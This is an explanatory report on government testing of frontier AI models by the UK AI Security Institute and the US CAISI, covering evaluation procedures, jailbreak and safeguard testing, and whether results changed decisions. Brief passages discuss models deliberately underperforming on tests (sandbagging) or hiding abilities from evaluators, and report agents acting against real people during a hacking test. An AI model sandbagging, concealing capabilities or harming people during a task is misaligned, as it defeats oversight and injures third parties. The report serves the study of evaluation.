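# Whether Government AI Evaluations Change What Governments and Companies Do

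## What government AI evaluations are and who is meant to use them

A government AI evaluation is a test of an AI model by a state body or a firm working for it. Most of the models tested are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Testers examine what a model could help someone do, particularly in hacking or in making chemical and biological weapons, and how well its protections withstand deliberate misuse. The best-known testers are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the US Commerce Department.

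Neither body is a regulator, so their results have an effect only when someone else acts on them, such as a company that fixes a fault or delays a launch, or a minister who issues a warning. Even excellent tests that officials quote in speeches may not lead to any such action, so the number of tests and the praise they receive are poor evidence that the results changed anyone's decisions.

### How governments came to test models

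Until late 2023, only the companies that built AI models tested whether they were safe, as Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, complained in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023). He had called the summit, which was held at Bletchley Park. The speed of AI progress had caught his government off guard. In the foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a minister described the release of ChatGPT as a "Sputnik moment". The UK government's short overview, *AI Safety Institute*, gives the institute's mission as minimising surprise to the country and to humanity. This mission is to learn about developments early and includes no promise to stop them.

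On 2 November, the summit's second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies agreed to cooperate on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement of the agreement, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the companies. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risks the day before but is not among the countries listed. The governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that models undergo outside tests before and after release, and they planned to share the results with other countries where the models would be used. Developers, the companies that train and release the models, remained responsible for doing their own tests. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute the same day, making the existing Frontier AI Taskforce permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety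 Institute*.

Peter Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. He told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better fitted its work on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Ministers announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would also have a criminal misuse team in partnership with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to an official statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

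This ruled out some kinds of testing the institute had already done. A year earlier, the AI Safety Institute (2024) had reported an experiment in which a language model gave career advice to imaginary teenagers. When told that a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time, compared with 13% when the parents were less affluent. Hacking and weapons remained in focus, appearing in both the 2024 plans and Kyle's letter. Official pages differ on where the institute sits in government. The AI Security Institute's own About page places it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page places it in the Cabinet Office.

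The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which was set up following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It sat within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and gave the centre new duties. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable" risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, examine foreign adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and guard American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

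President Trump then ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). By November, CAISI had become CAISSI. The duties listed on its official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

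### One evaluation from start to finish

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the procedure in detail and covers UK AISI's first year of testing. The steps probably still come in the same order, though their details will have changed since then.

The institute has never had the capacity to test every model, so its testers first choose those that seem most likely to have harmful capabilities. They judge this roughly by how much computing went into training and how many people will have access to the model. They know this can miss dangerous systems. Ideally, they would test a model before release and again whenever something important changes, such as when the developer connects it to web search or outsiders find a new way to get more out of it.

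UK AISI then designs its tests and scoring rules and drafts its report before the model arrives, because the company may be close to its launch date by then. Staff use one code name for the company and another for the exercise.

The two sides then have to agree on what the testers will receive. Giving testers a model before its public release is called pre-deployment access, and the term covers many levels of access. An ordinary customer's account is much less useful than what UK AISI asks for, because the public version of a model has safeguards, which are measures that stop it from giving harmful help. One kind of safeguard is training that teaches the model to refuse. Another is a classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. UK AISI wants a "helpful-only" version without the refusal training, the ability to switch other safeguards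 on and off, and a way to train the model further. It also wants conversations with the company's engineers, the company's own test results for comparison, and guarantees that the company will not log what the testers type. A developer that kept a record of the questions could prepare its next model for them. CAISI also frequently gets models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

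Once the testers have access to the model, they run capability tests, which measure what it can do. The tests that take the least work are sets of questions, with a second AI model marking the answers against experts' guidelines. In one early series, the institute put 101 microbiology questions to successive language models, and accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In other tests, the model acts as an agent. It is given software tools and must find a hidden string of text, the "flag", on a target computer. Uplift studies take the most work. People attempt a task with the model's help, and researchers compare them with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

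Some of these methods give stronger evidence than others. UK AISI warns against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Results also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability through better instructions, tools or extra training. UK AISI admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker might. A high score therefore shows that a model can do something under test conditions, but a low score may show only that the testers did not elicit its full ability.

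Safeguard tests measure how much effort it takes to get round a model's protections. A jailbreak is a trick that makes a model give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. Much of the search for jailbreaks is red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that somebody can fix the weakness. Red-teamers also test what a model can do. An expert might take the model through the steps of a particular crime, or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. In early work with the firm Faculty AI, the AI Safety Institute found that basic prompting broke a language model's safeguards immediately, and that fairly unskilled people could carry out more sophisticated jailbreaks in a couple of hours.

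A developer needs both kinds of result. The capability test, run with the safeguards off, gives an idea of how much harm is possible if the safeguards fail, and the safeguard test shows how easily they fail. A model that is very good at hacking may be tolerable if its safeguards hold for weeks, and weak safeguards may not matter much on a model with limited capabilities.

Testers may not have enough time for all of this. UK AISI planned to start with automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checking and reporting. Worrying results would trigger another one to two weeks of manual work, and a significant jump in capability would justify a full examination lasting several weeks. A fixed launch date is therefore the biggest problem for the models that need the most testing. The institute considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, but it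 regarded how similar the two models must be as an open question.

The testers then report privately to the developer, before release if the schedule allows. The developer can use the report to fix specific problems, such as an attack that works or a failure to refuse. Britain's AI Safety Institute did not guarantee that its feedback was accurate and took no responsibility for the company's decision to release. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, from August 2024, the American institute also planned to send developers suggestions for safety improvements, in collaboration with the British one.

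Government evaluators brief officials separately from developers. UK AISI informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments about new capabilities and risks. CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies who regularly give feedback and may join an evaluation. The needs of the two audiences can conflict. For example, UK AISI was still working out how to tell a developer about a finding that might bear on national security.

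A public report comes last, if there is one. UK AISI keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can game the tests, and it publishes only some of its results. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that CAISI has stopped publishing its research. A government's findings may also appear, in the company's own words, in the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Some findings appear in neither place. A developer can fix a problem after a private report without any public record of the fix, so published documents probably miss some changed decisions, and nobody outside can say how many.

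### What the institutes promised, and to whom

One of the main reasons the institutes have given for the work is to inform governments. Ilott and Leung, UK AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that evaluations give governments an empirical basis to decide "if, when and how to intervene". Another is to help developers improve their models. NIST speaks of "driving voluntary product improvements", and UK AISI says its access lets it support companies' safety decisions.

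The third reason is to build a science of testing, which UK AISI has pursued partly by giving away Inspect, its software for running evaluations. That science is still young. On 24 November 2026, three years after the Bletchley summit, the American centre asked for public comment on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first draft of best practices.

The institutes have not offered safety certificates, so a company that presents a government test as proof that its system is safe is claiming more than the testers do. The AI Security Institute considers the science "too nascent" for an independent test to give confident assurance that a system is safe, and Ilott and Leung wrote that the institute never endorses the safety of a particular model.

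UK AISI wanted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would trigger particular precautions, and advance agreement on which test results count as crossing them. It called this a gold standard but had only begun work on it. Without such thresholds, two sensible officials can read the same test result and reach different conclusions about what to do.

The people who use government AI evaluations face different decisions. At an AI developer, the safety team chooses which weaknesses to fix, and the people in charge of the release judge whether the safeguards are good enough to launch on the planned date. Ministers choose whether to legislate, warn the public or do nothing. Security agencies want to know what attackers will soon be able to do with a model, and how capable rival states' systems are. A regulator has to decide whether a finding falls under a rule it can enforce.

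Other intended users are organisations that buy AI or have to defend themselves against it. NIST has announced that CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation at the point of federal procurement. A hospital or bank might use a test result without buying anything. If it learns that a new model can break into networks like its own, it has a reason to patch its systems sooner.

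None of these users can be sure of getting a result, because access to models in Britain and the United States has depended on voluntary agreements. According to a statement to the UK Parliament, the companies at Bletchley agreed to support "appropriate" independent testing of their next models. A year later, Ilott and Leung reported that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing. They called this critical to its power and independence, which suggests they considered voluntary cooperation a weak basis for its work. Under a voluntary arrangement, a developer can in principle hand over a model late, refuse to disable its safeguards for testing, or withhold it entirely.

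The American agreements began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum allowing access to major new models before and after release. CAISI later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Meta, Amazon Web Services and Mistral AI had joined the Bletchley statement but were not among the five.

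By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. UK AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year. The two figures are hard to compare because one model can go through several evaluations. NIST did not break down CAISI's total by developer or timing, or say how many of the evaluations led a company to change a model or its launch.

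## How a test result can change a decision

A test result changes a decision only if it reaches someone with the power to act, while there is still time, and points to something that person could do. The person also has to believe the result, and it has to lead them to choose differently than they would have without it. For example, a bad result does not change the decision of a company that had already decided to delay its launch.

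### Where results get lost

Companies do not give every model to government testers. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had released the model without giving it to UK AISI, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that more such releases might follow.

The effect of a test result depends heavily on who receives it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes safety engineers, who work for the developer or an outside auditor, from the executive at a company or regulator who decides whether a model goes ahead. Engineers can repair a fault, but they usually can't change a launch date. If a serious finding reaches only them, the developer may patch the model when it should have delayed the launch. In November 2026, UK AISI's directors addressed the prime minister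 by publishing de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). A prime minister can propose a law but cannot repair a model.

Timing matters because changes are harder to make after release, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Even when a result arrives quickly, the repair can take a long time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one company's testing programme for five months. Findings came in every fortnight, but the company changed its live system only three times. The paper takes this as a sign that the company lacked repair capacity rather than information, but notes that a policy of bundling many changes into a few releases would produce the same pattern. This was a private programme, but the same problem would arise if a government institute reported findings faster than a developer could make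 repairs.

Other results arrive in time, but no one can tell from them what to do. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) reviewed what leading developers disclosed about their own tests and found much of it "too vague to inform policy". Meta published only one sentence on whether its Llama 3.1 model could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, saying that it had detected no "meaningful uplift". An official could not tell from this whether Meta had tested the model with its safeguards on or off. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) recommends that test reports name the decisions they are meant to inform and the results that would trigger each action, such as a redesign or closer monitoring.

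In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) propose identifying the decision a test will inform before building the test. In their example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official cares only about the next year and one state, so if the state has no nuclear plants, the testers can ignore nuclear scenarios. The official is also worried about insiders, who already know the target's systems. Scouting a target from outside therefore matters little, and the testers can concentrate on whether the AI system helps someone move undetected between machines inside a network.

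The recipient may also have good reasons to doubt the result. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about one test configuration if it leaves out how the testers prompted and equipped the model. Other doubts are convenient for the recipient. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) expect people under commercial or political pressure to argue that the science of testing is too young to justify slowing down. People can use that argument against any unwelcome result, since the institutes themselves say that the science is young. The tester's independence and access to the model also affect whether anyone believes the result.

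Finally, the recipient may believe the result and do the same thing anyway. Doctors have thought about this problem for decades. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how the doctor manages the patient. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* gives the example of a feverish child in a country where malaria is common. Malaria can kill the child and treatment is fairly cheap, so without a test the doctor should treat. Testing also costs money, so it makes sense only if a negative result would lead the doctor to withhold the drug.

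### What a test is worth

Decision theory has a measure for this, the value of information. To calculate it, take the expected loss under the best choice without the test, and subtract the expected loss when the choice may depend on the result. The expected loss is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability. With *a* for the action, *L* for the loss and *r* for the test result, the value is

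$$V = \min_a E[L(a)] - E_r\left[\min_a E[L(a)\mid r]\right]$$

In an invented example, a company is about to release a model that has a 20% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing it with the flaw would cause a loss of 100 units. Delaying the launch to fix the model would prevent that loss but cause a loss of 10. Without a test, releasing the model causes an average loss of 20, so the best choice is always to fix it and lose 10.

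Suppose a test flags 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If 20 out of 100 models have the flaw, the test flags 16 of them, along with 8 of the 80 sound models. The company delays these 24 models at a cost of 10 each, or 240 in total. It releases the other 76, including 4 flawed ones that cost 100 each. The total is 640, or 6.4 per model. Delaying every model would cost 10 per model, so the test is worth 3.6 per model.

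If the test catches only 50% of flaws, 82 models get a clean result and 10 of those are flawed. A model with a clean result then has a 12% chance of a flaw, so releasing it costs 12 on average, compared with 10 for fixing it. The company should fix the model whatever the test finds, so the test is worth nothing. The test becomes useful only if it catches more than 60% of flaws. At exactly 60%, 8 of 80 models with clean results are flawed, and releasing costs the same on average as fixing.

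A test can also be worthless because the decision-maker is already too sure. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two cut-offs that Pauker and Kassirer introduced for the probability of disease. A doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one. For the test that catches 80% of flaws, these cut-offs are about 1.4% and 33%. A company that put the chance of a flaw at 40% would fix the model even after a clean result. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* compares two patients who both test negative for tuberculosis. The doctor treats only the one who was more likely to have the disease before the test.

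*Application of GRADE* describes a medical panel that asked its members how sure they would need to be before treating a disease or ruling it out. Their answers affected how accurate a test had to be to be useful. A developer could likewise say in advance what probability of a serious flaw would make it postpone a launch.

How good a test has to be depends on what the decision-maker would do without it. In the example, the company would have fixed every model anyway, so all of the benefit comes from clean results, which let it skip 76 of the delays. If a delay costs 30 instead of 10, the company's best choice without a test is to release, at an expected cost of 20. The benefit then comes from alarms, which lead the company to fix models it would otherwise have released. The weak test that catches only half of the flaws was worthless when a delay cost 10, but now it lowers the expected cost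 to 15.4 and so is worth 4.6.

Whether a test result changes a decision also depends on who would bear the damage from a flaw. Suppose a delay again costs 10, but the company would bear only a tenth of the damage and the public would bear the rest. After an alarm from the better test, the chance of a flaw is two in three. The company's own expected loss from releasing is about 6.7, which is less than the cost of delay, so it releases. A government that counts the whole expected loss, about 67, would want the delay, even if it and the company both fully believe the test result.

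Nobody can fill in these numbers with much confidence for a real AI model. The catch rate is probably the hardest to estimate, because measuring it would require a collection of models already known to be dangerous. The formula also treats each test as a single event, but Gekker and colleagues point out that an overly strict test can lead to unnecessary restrictions and then to a loss of trust, so people may ignore the test when a real danger appears.

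### Which results support which actions

A reproducible flaw is the easiest result to act on. If testers find a jailbreak that works every time, the developer can run it, change the safeguards and run it again. The developer hardly needs to trust the testers, because it can see the problem for itself. Many of the safeguard fixes of 2025 began with findings like this. But a repair may stop one attack and leave similar ones working, so the developer also needs to measure how well the whole system holds up. In OpenAI's own testing, reported in *Path to Astra*, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got through.

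A score is most useful for deciding whether to release a model when everyone has agreed on the threshold beforehand. Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are easy to measure, correspond closely to a real threat and leave experts little room to disagree about whether a model has crossed them. They would much rather have the argument while designing the test than after the score is in, when a launch may depend on the answer.

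One score is often not enough. Bowen and colleagues combine what a model can do without safeguards with how it responds to dangerous requests when the safeguards are on:

| | Model reliably refuses | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Release is probably safe, even as a download | Release may be safe, but strengthen safeguards before the next model |
| Dangerous capability found | Release only as a controlled online service, and protect the model from theft | Strengthen safeguards before any release |

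*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) applied two thresholds to four older models, 60% accuracy on questions about hazardous chemistry and 20% compliance with dangerous requests. GPT-4o exceeded both, with an accuracy of 70–75% and a compliance rate of 50%. OpenAI's o1 was about as accurate but complied less than 15% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the accuracy threshold at 55%. Bowen and colleagues say they chose the thresholds arbitrarily. With the same test results, an accuracy threshold of 50% would have put Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same category as o1.

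A trend in test results helps people decide how quickly to prepare, though it does not tell a developer what to fix. In April 2026, UK AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack against a small, weakly defended network. It then built harder simulations, ending with Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), Zero Energy took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it. A security chief who had planned to replace old systems over three years might reasonably do it sooner. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests of today's models cannot reliably predict what later ones will do, so the trend is better evidence that preparation is urgent than that it must be finished by a particular date.

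Comparing models helps people choose between products and plan for rivals and imitators. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that pattern holds, defenders have roughly half a year after a closed model first shows a worrying skill before a downloadable model, which its maker can no longer control, has it too. These comparisons are fair only if testers try equally hard with each model, and the institute has acknowledged that it is unsure how much effort to put into tailoring its tests to each one when time is short.

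### What a lower bound can support

AI tests provide the weakest evidence when they find no dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. If a model breaks into a test network, it can do at least that much. If it fails, the testers may not have found the right way to use it. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a benchmark. (A buffer overflow is a software flaw that lets a program write more data into memory than it has set aside room for.) Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around a model), and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

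Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests could in principle rule out the risk that people will misuse a model. Testers would only need to find what attackers could get the model to do, not everything it can do. Access to versions without safety training gives testers an advantage over attackers, but this largely disappears if the model leaks or the developer publishes it. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that current testers are good enough, especially compared with a hostile state. They are more pessimistic about AI systems that act on their own, because such a system might use abilities that no tester found or deliberately do badly on the test (sandbagging).

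Later work mostly accepts that testing cannot establish everything a model could ever do, but differs over how much can still be done. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that testers put in about as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, using extra training, better prompts and more computing power. Testers then only have to estimate what a certain kind of attacker could achieve. This is a sensible target for misuse, but the paper concedes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and that the right amount of effort is an open question.

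*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues mathematically that the limit is stricter. A model that can tell apart every pair of inputs its evaluator can, and perhaps more, could answer exactly as a weaker model would, and the evaluator would see no difference. But a model that cannot tell two inputs apart cannot fake doing so. Behaviour alone can therefore show that a model has this basic ability but not that it lacks it, unless the tester assumes that the model is cooperating. Trying harder to draw out the ability would not expose a perfect imitation. The argument establishes that such concealment is possible, but doesn't show that any existing model hides its abilities this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

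The lower bound also needs some care because a test can make a model look better than it is, although Barnett and Thiergart write that success on a task "conclusively establishes" the capability. Gekker and colleagues note that a model may remember the solution from its training data. The AI Security Institute warns that testers can overestimate a model if they refine their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring.

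UK AISI's Zero Energy simulation shows how much uncertainty a decision-maker can accept in a test result. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A set-up error had given the models more access to internal systems than the testers intended. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further reasons for caution, including that the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, one of Windows' main protections was off and no security team was fighting back. UK AISI nevertheless called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools or a human guide might have taken the models further.

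The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, responded by telling organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The NCSC's advice did not depend on such proof, because better defences are worth having if the models can do roughly what they did in the test, and even more so if they can do better.

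A lower bound can support other decisions for which a demonstrated danger is reason enough to act. A developer can repair a safeguard or restrict who may use a model, and a minister can issue a warning. A lower bound is much weaker support for removing a safeguard, declaring a model safe or publishing it for download, because these decisions rely on the model being unable to do something. Releasing a model as an online service is in between, because the developer can watch for misuse and withdraw the model if someone finds a way to make it do more than the tests showed.

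Barnett and Thiergart also conclude that somebody should act no later than when a model gets a bad result. They want "red lines" set well below the level of real danger, and a commitment to stop development when a model crosses one and resume only when the developer has a much better argument for safety. They expect developers to have strong incentives at that point to make quick, incomplete fixes. Low thresholds will sometimes hold up a harmless model, so how low to set them depends on how bad a delay would be and how bad the harm would be.

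Government tests are therefore most useful when the people in charge would otherwise go ahead. In the example, when a delay cost 30, the company only had to act on the alarms, and even a poor test helped. When a delay cost 10, it had to rely on the clean results, and a test that missed half the flaws was no use. A company preparing a commercial launch normally intends to go ahead, so an institute can change its decision even if it can't show that a model is safe.

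### How to judge whether a result had influence

A changed decision is one that would have been different, or later, without the test result. The evidence for one can be weak or strong, and it helps to have a scale:

1. Test done: a government body tested the model.
2. Result cited: a company or official mentioned the result, perhaps with praise.
3. Action followed: somebody then did something that fits the result.
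4. Decision-maker credits the result: the person or body that acted gave the result as a reason.
5. Alternative ruled out: there is good evidence that the decision would have been different or later without it.

The promises Prime Minister Andy Burnham made in the week of UK AISI's letter reach the third level. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports that he committed to pushing for major safeguards before the G20 summit he will host in November 2027. But a cyber-attack had just hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and either the attack or the letter alone might have been enough to prompt the promises. A commentator quoted in the article gave them joint credit.

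The NCSC's warning reaches the fourth level because Haigh built it around the Zero Energy result. He acknowledged that only the urgency of his advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The agency would probably have recommended passkeys and faster patching anyway, so the test probably affected when it issued the warning and how strongly it worded it. Whether any hospital or bank then decided to patch its systems sooner is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

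UK AISI has also changed its own behaviour because of a test. It paused its riskiest hacking tests after its AI agents acted against real people during one of them, as *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026) explains. This is fourth-level evidence from a body that was both tester and decision-maker, although similar incidents elsewhere might eventually have led it to tighten its security anyway.

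A decision-maker's statement that a test influenced a decision is useful evidence, but it can mislead. A company may thank an institute to keep on good terms with the government, and a minister may cite a test to defend a policy that was already settled. Stronger evidence that the test changed the decision would be, for example, a launch plan that the company made before the test and dropped afterwards, or a repair that matches a detail only the testers had found. A comparison with a similar model that nobody tested would be better still, but such comparisons are hard to find. *Reliability of AI Agents* could not estimate the value of its company's testing because every part of the system had been tested.

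The levels do not always appear in order, because a developer's private fix can be a changed decision that nobody ever cites.

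## Tests before release in 2024 and 2025: joint reports and safeguard fixes

In late 2024 the American and British institutes tested two AI models shortly before release and published the scores. In 2025 they spent months trying to break the safeguards around newer models, and told the companies about the weaknesses they found. No public evidence shows that the 2024 scores changed a launch, but OpenAI and Anthropic both say they fixed their systems because of the 2025 findings. Both rounds of testing were done under voluntary agreements with the same two companies, so the different outcomes are probably due to what the testers produced and how they delivered it.

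### The dispute over early access

The institutes first needed access to unreleased models, and in early 2024 it was unclear whether they would get it. In February the Financial Times quoted people close to the companies, who said the companies had no legal duty to change or delay a release because of the British institute's tests. The companies also wanted the institute to work faster, according to China Daily, which relayed the story. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, replied on LinkedIn that the companies had agreed that governments should test models before release. Both statements could be true, because a company can agree to a test without agreeing to act on the result.

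Politico then reported that most of the companies were not allowing the tests at all. According to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, only Google DeepMind had shared its models with UK AISI before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to do so. Anthropic's releases included Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful language model then available to the public. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, gave a similar count in May. However, its *Safety first?* (2024) cites "recent reporting" for the count, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

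UK AISI gave a more favourable account that month. It had tested one advanced model before release, and it reported "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing others. Testing one model in about six months is consistent with Politico's story.

It is hard to say whether anyone broke a promise, because the companies at Bletchley promised only to support "appropriate" testing. No published text seems to have settled which models they would hand over, how early, or with what level of access. A company that didn't submit one of its models could argue that it had followed the wording of the agreement, even if it had ignored the purpose.

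In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums with the American institute that were more definite, expressly covering access to models before release. Within four months, the institutes had tested a new model from each company.

### The joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes gave the company their findings before the release and published them four weeks after it, on 19 November. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) noted that the two had never shared results from parallel tests of an unreleased model. They published their report on OpenAI's o1 in December, the same month OpenAI released the model.

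The institutes ran separate tests and compared methods and findings. Both reports cover hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and the Claude report also covers safeguards. Staff first ran practice tasks, looked for problems that might be holding the model back, and adjusted their prompts and software before running the full tests (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). In the agent tasks, the model proposed a command, the testers' software ran it on an isolated computer, and the model saw the output before choosing its next step. In the American hacking test of o1, each model had ten attempts at each of 40 challenges. An attempt ended when the model submitted the hidden flag or had used 100 messages.

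The testers also ran older models that the public could already use. This let them estimate what the new model would add to the abilities already available to an attacker. The hacking results come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and from the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024):

| Hacking test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best older model, November report | o1 | Best older model, December report |
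|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |

The gap between 32.5% and 35% is one challenge out of 40. The British figures also differ between reports for the same models. In November, the upgraded Claude had the highest score of the four models the institutes compared, 36%. In December, the same four models were the comparison group for o1, and one of them scored 46%. The models had not changed, so presumably the testing set-up had, perhaps in how many attempts each model received. An official comparing the two reports could easily think the models had improved.

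In the other tests, the upgraded Claude did somewhat better than its predecessors. When the American institute asked it to improve machine-learning models, its gains averaged 57% of the best human improvement, compared with 48% for the best older model. In UK AISI's tests, it completed 66% of software engineering tasks, compared with 64% for the best older model, and 47% of general reasoning tasks, compared with 35%. It did significantly worse than human experts on most of the American institute's multiple-choice questions about practical biology, but with bioinformatics tools it beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences. UK AISI chose not to publish its results on biology, probably the most sensitive subject, so only the American institute's are public.

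The American institute tried publicly available jailbreaks on the model, and most of them got past its safeguards. UK AISI added some of its own and found that people could "routinely" get around the safeguards. Both institutes said this matched earlier research on other companies' models. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued that the biology and safeguard results showed significant shortcomings and raised "alarming questions" about AI safety.

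US AISI and UK AISI tested an early version of o1 that made errors when using tools and formatting its answers. The testers changed their software to help it recover, but it still solved only 79% of UK AISI's easiest hacking tasks, while an older model solved 90%. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The early version also lacked some safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public version, though this matters less in a capability test.

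Both reports say that the testers had "a limited period" of access before release, though neither gives the number of days, and that real users will probably find ways to get more out of the models. The testers also spent far less on each task than hiring a person to do it would have cost, which is another reason to treat the scores as lower bounds.

There is no public evidence that either company delayed or changed its model because of these tests. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint testing as part of the company's work with outside experts, so the Claude report reaches the second level of the scale in the previous section, which is being cited. Anthropic may have made changes privately, but NIST's summary of the tests does not mention any.

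The results gave the companies little reason to change their plans. The published evidence suggests that the new models were mostly only modestly more capable than those already on sale, so withholding one would not have hindered an attacker much. The jailbreak finding was also familiar, since UK AISI's tests in April 2024 had found that even basic jailbreaks worked on publicly available models. According to Bowen and colleagues' table, weak safeguards alone would not have ruled out a release.

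Both reports also state that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether the model is "safe or appropriate for release". This caveat was honest, given how little the tests covered, but it left executives with percentages and no official threshold for an acceptable score.

The tests may have been more useful inside government. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, read records of o1's hacking attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. The review gave security officials a close look at an unfamiliar technology, although nobody has tied it to a particular decision.

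### Testing models and testing products

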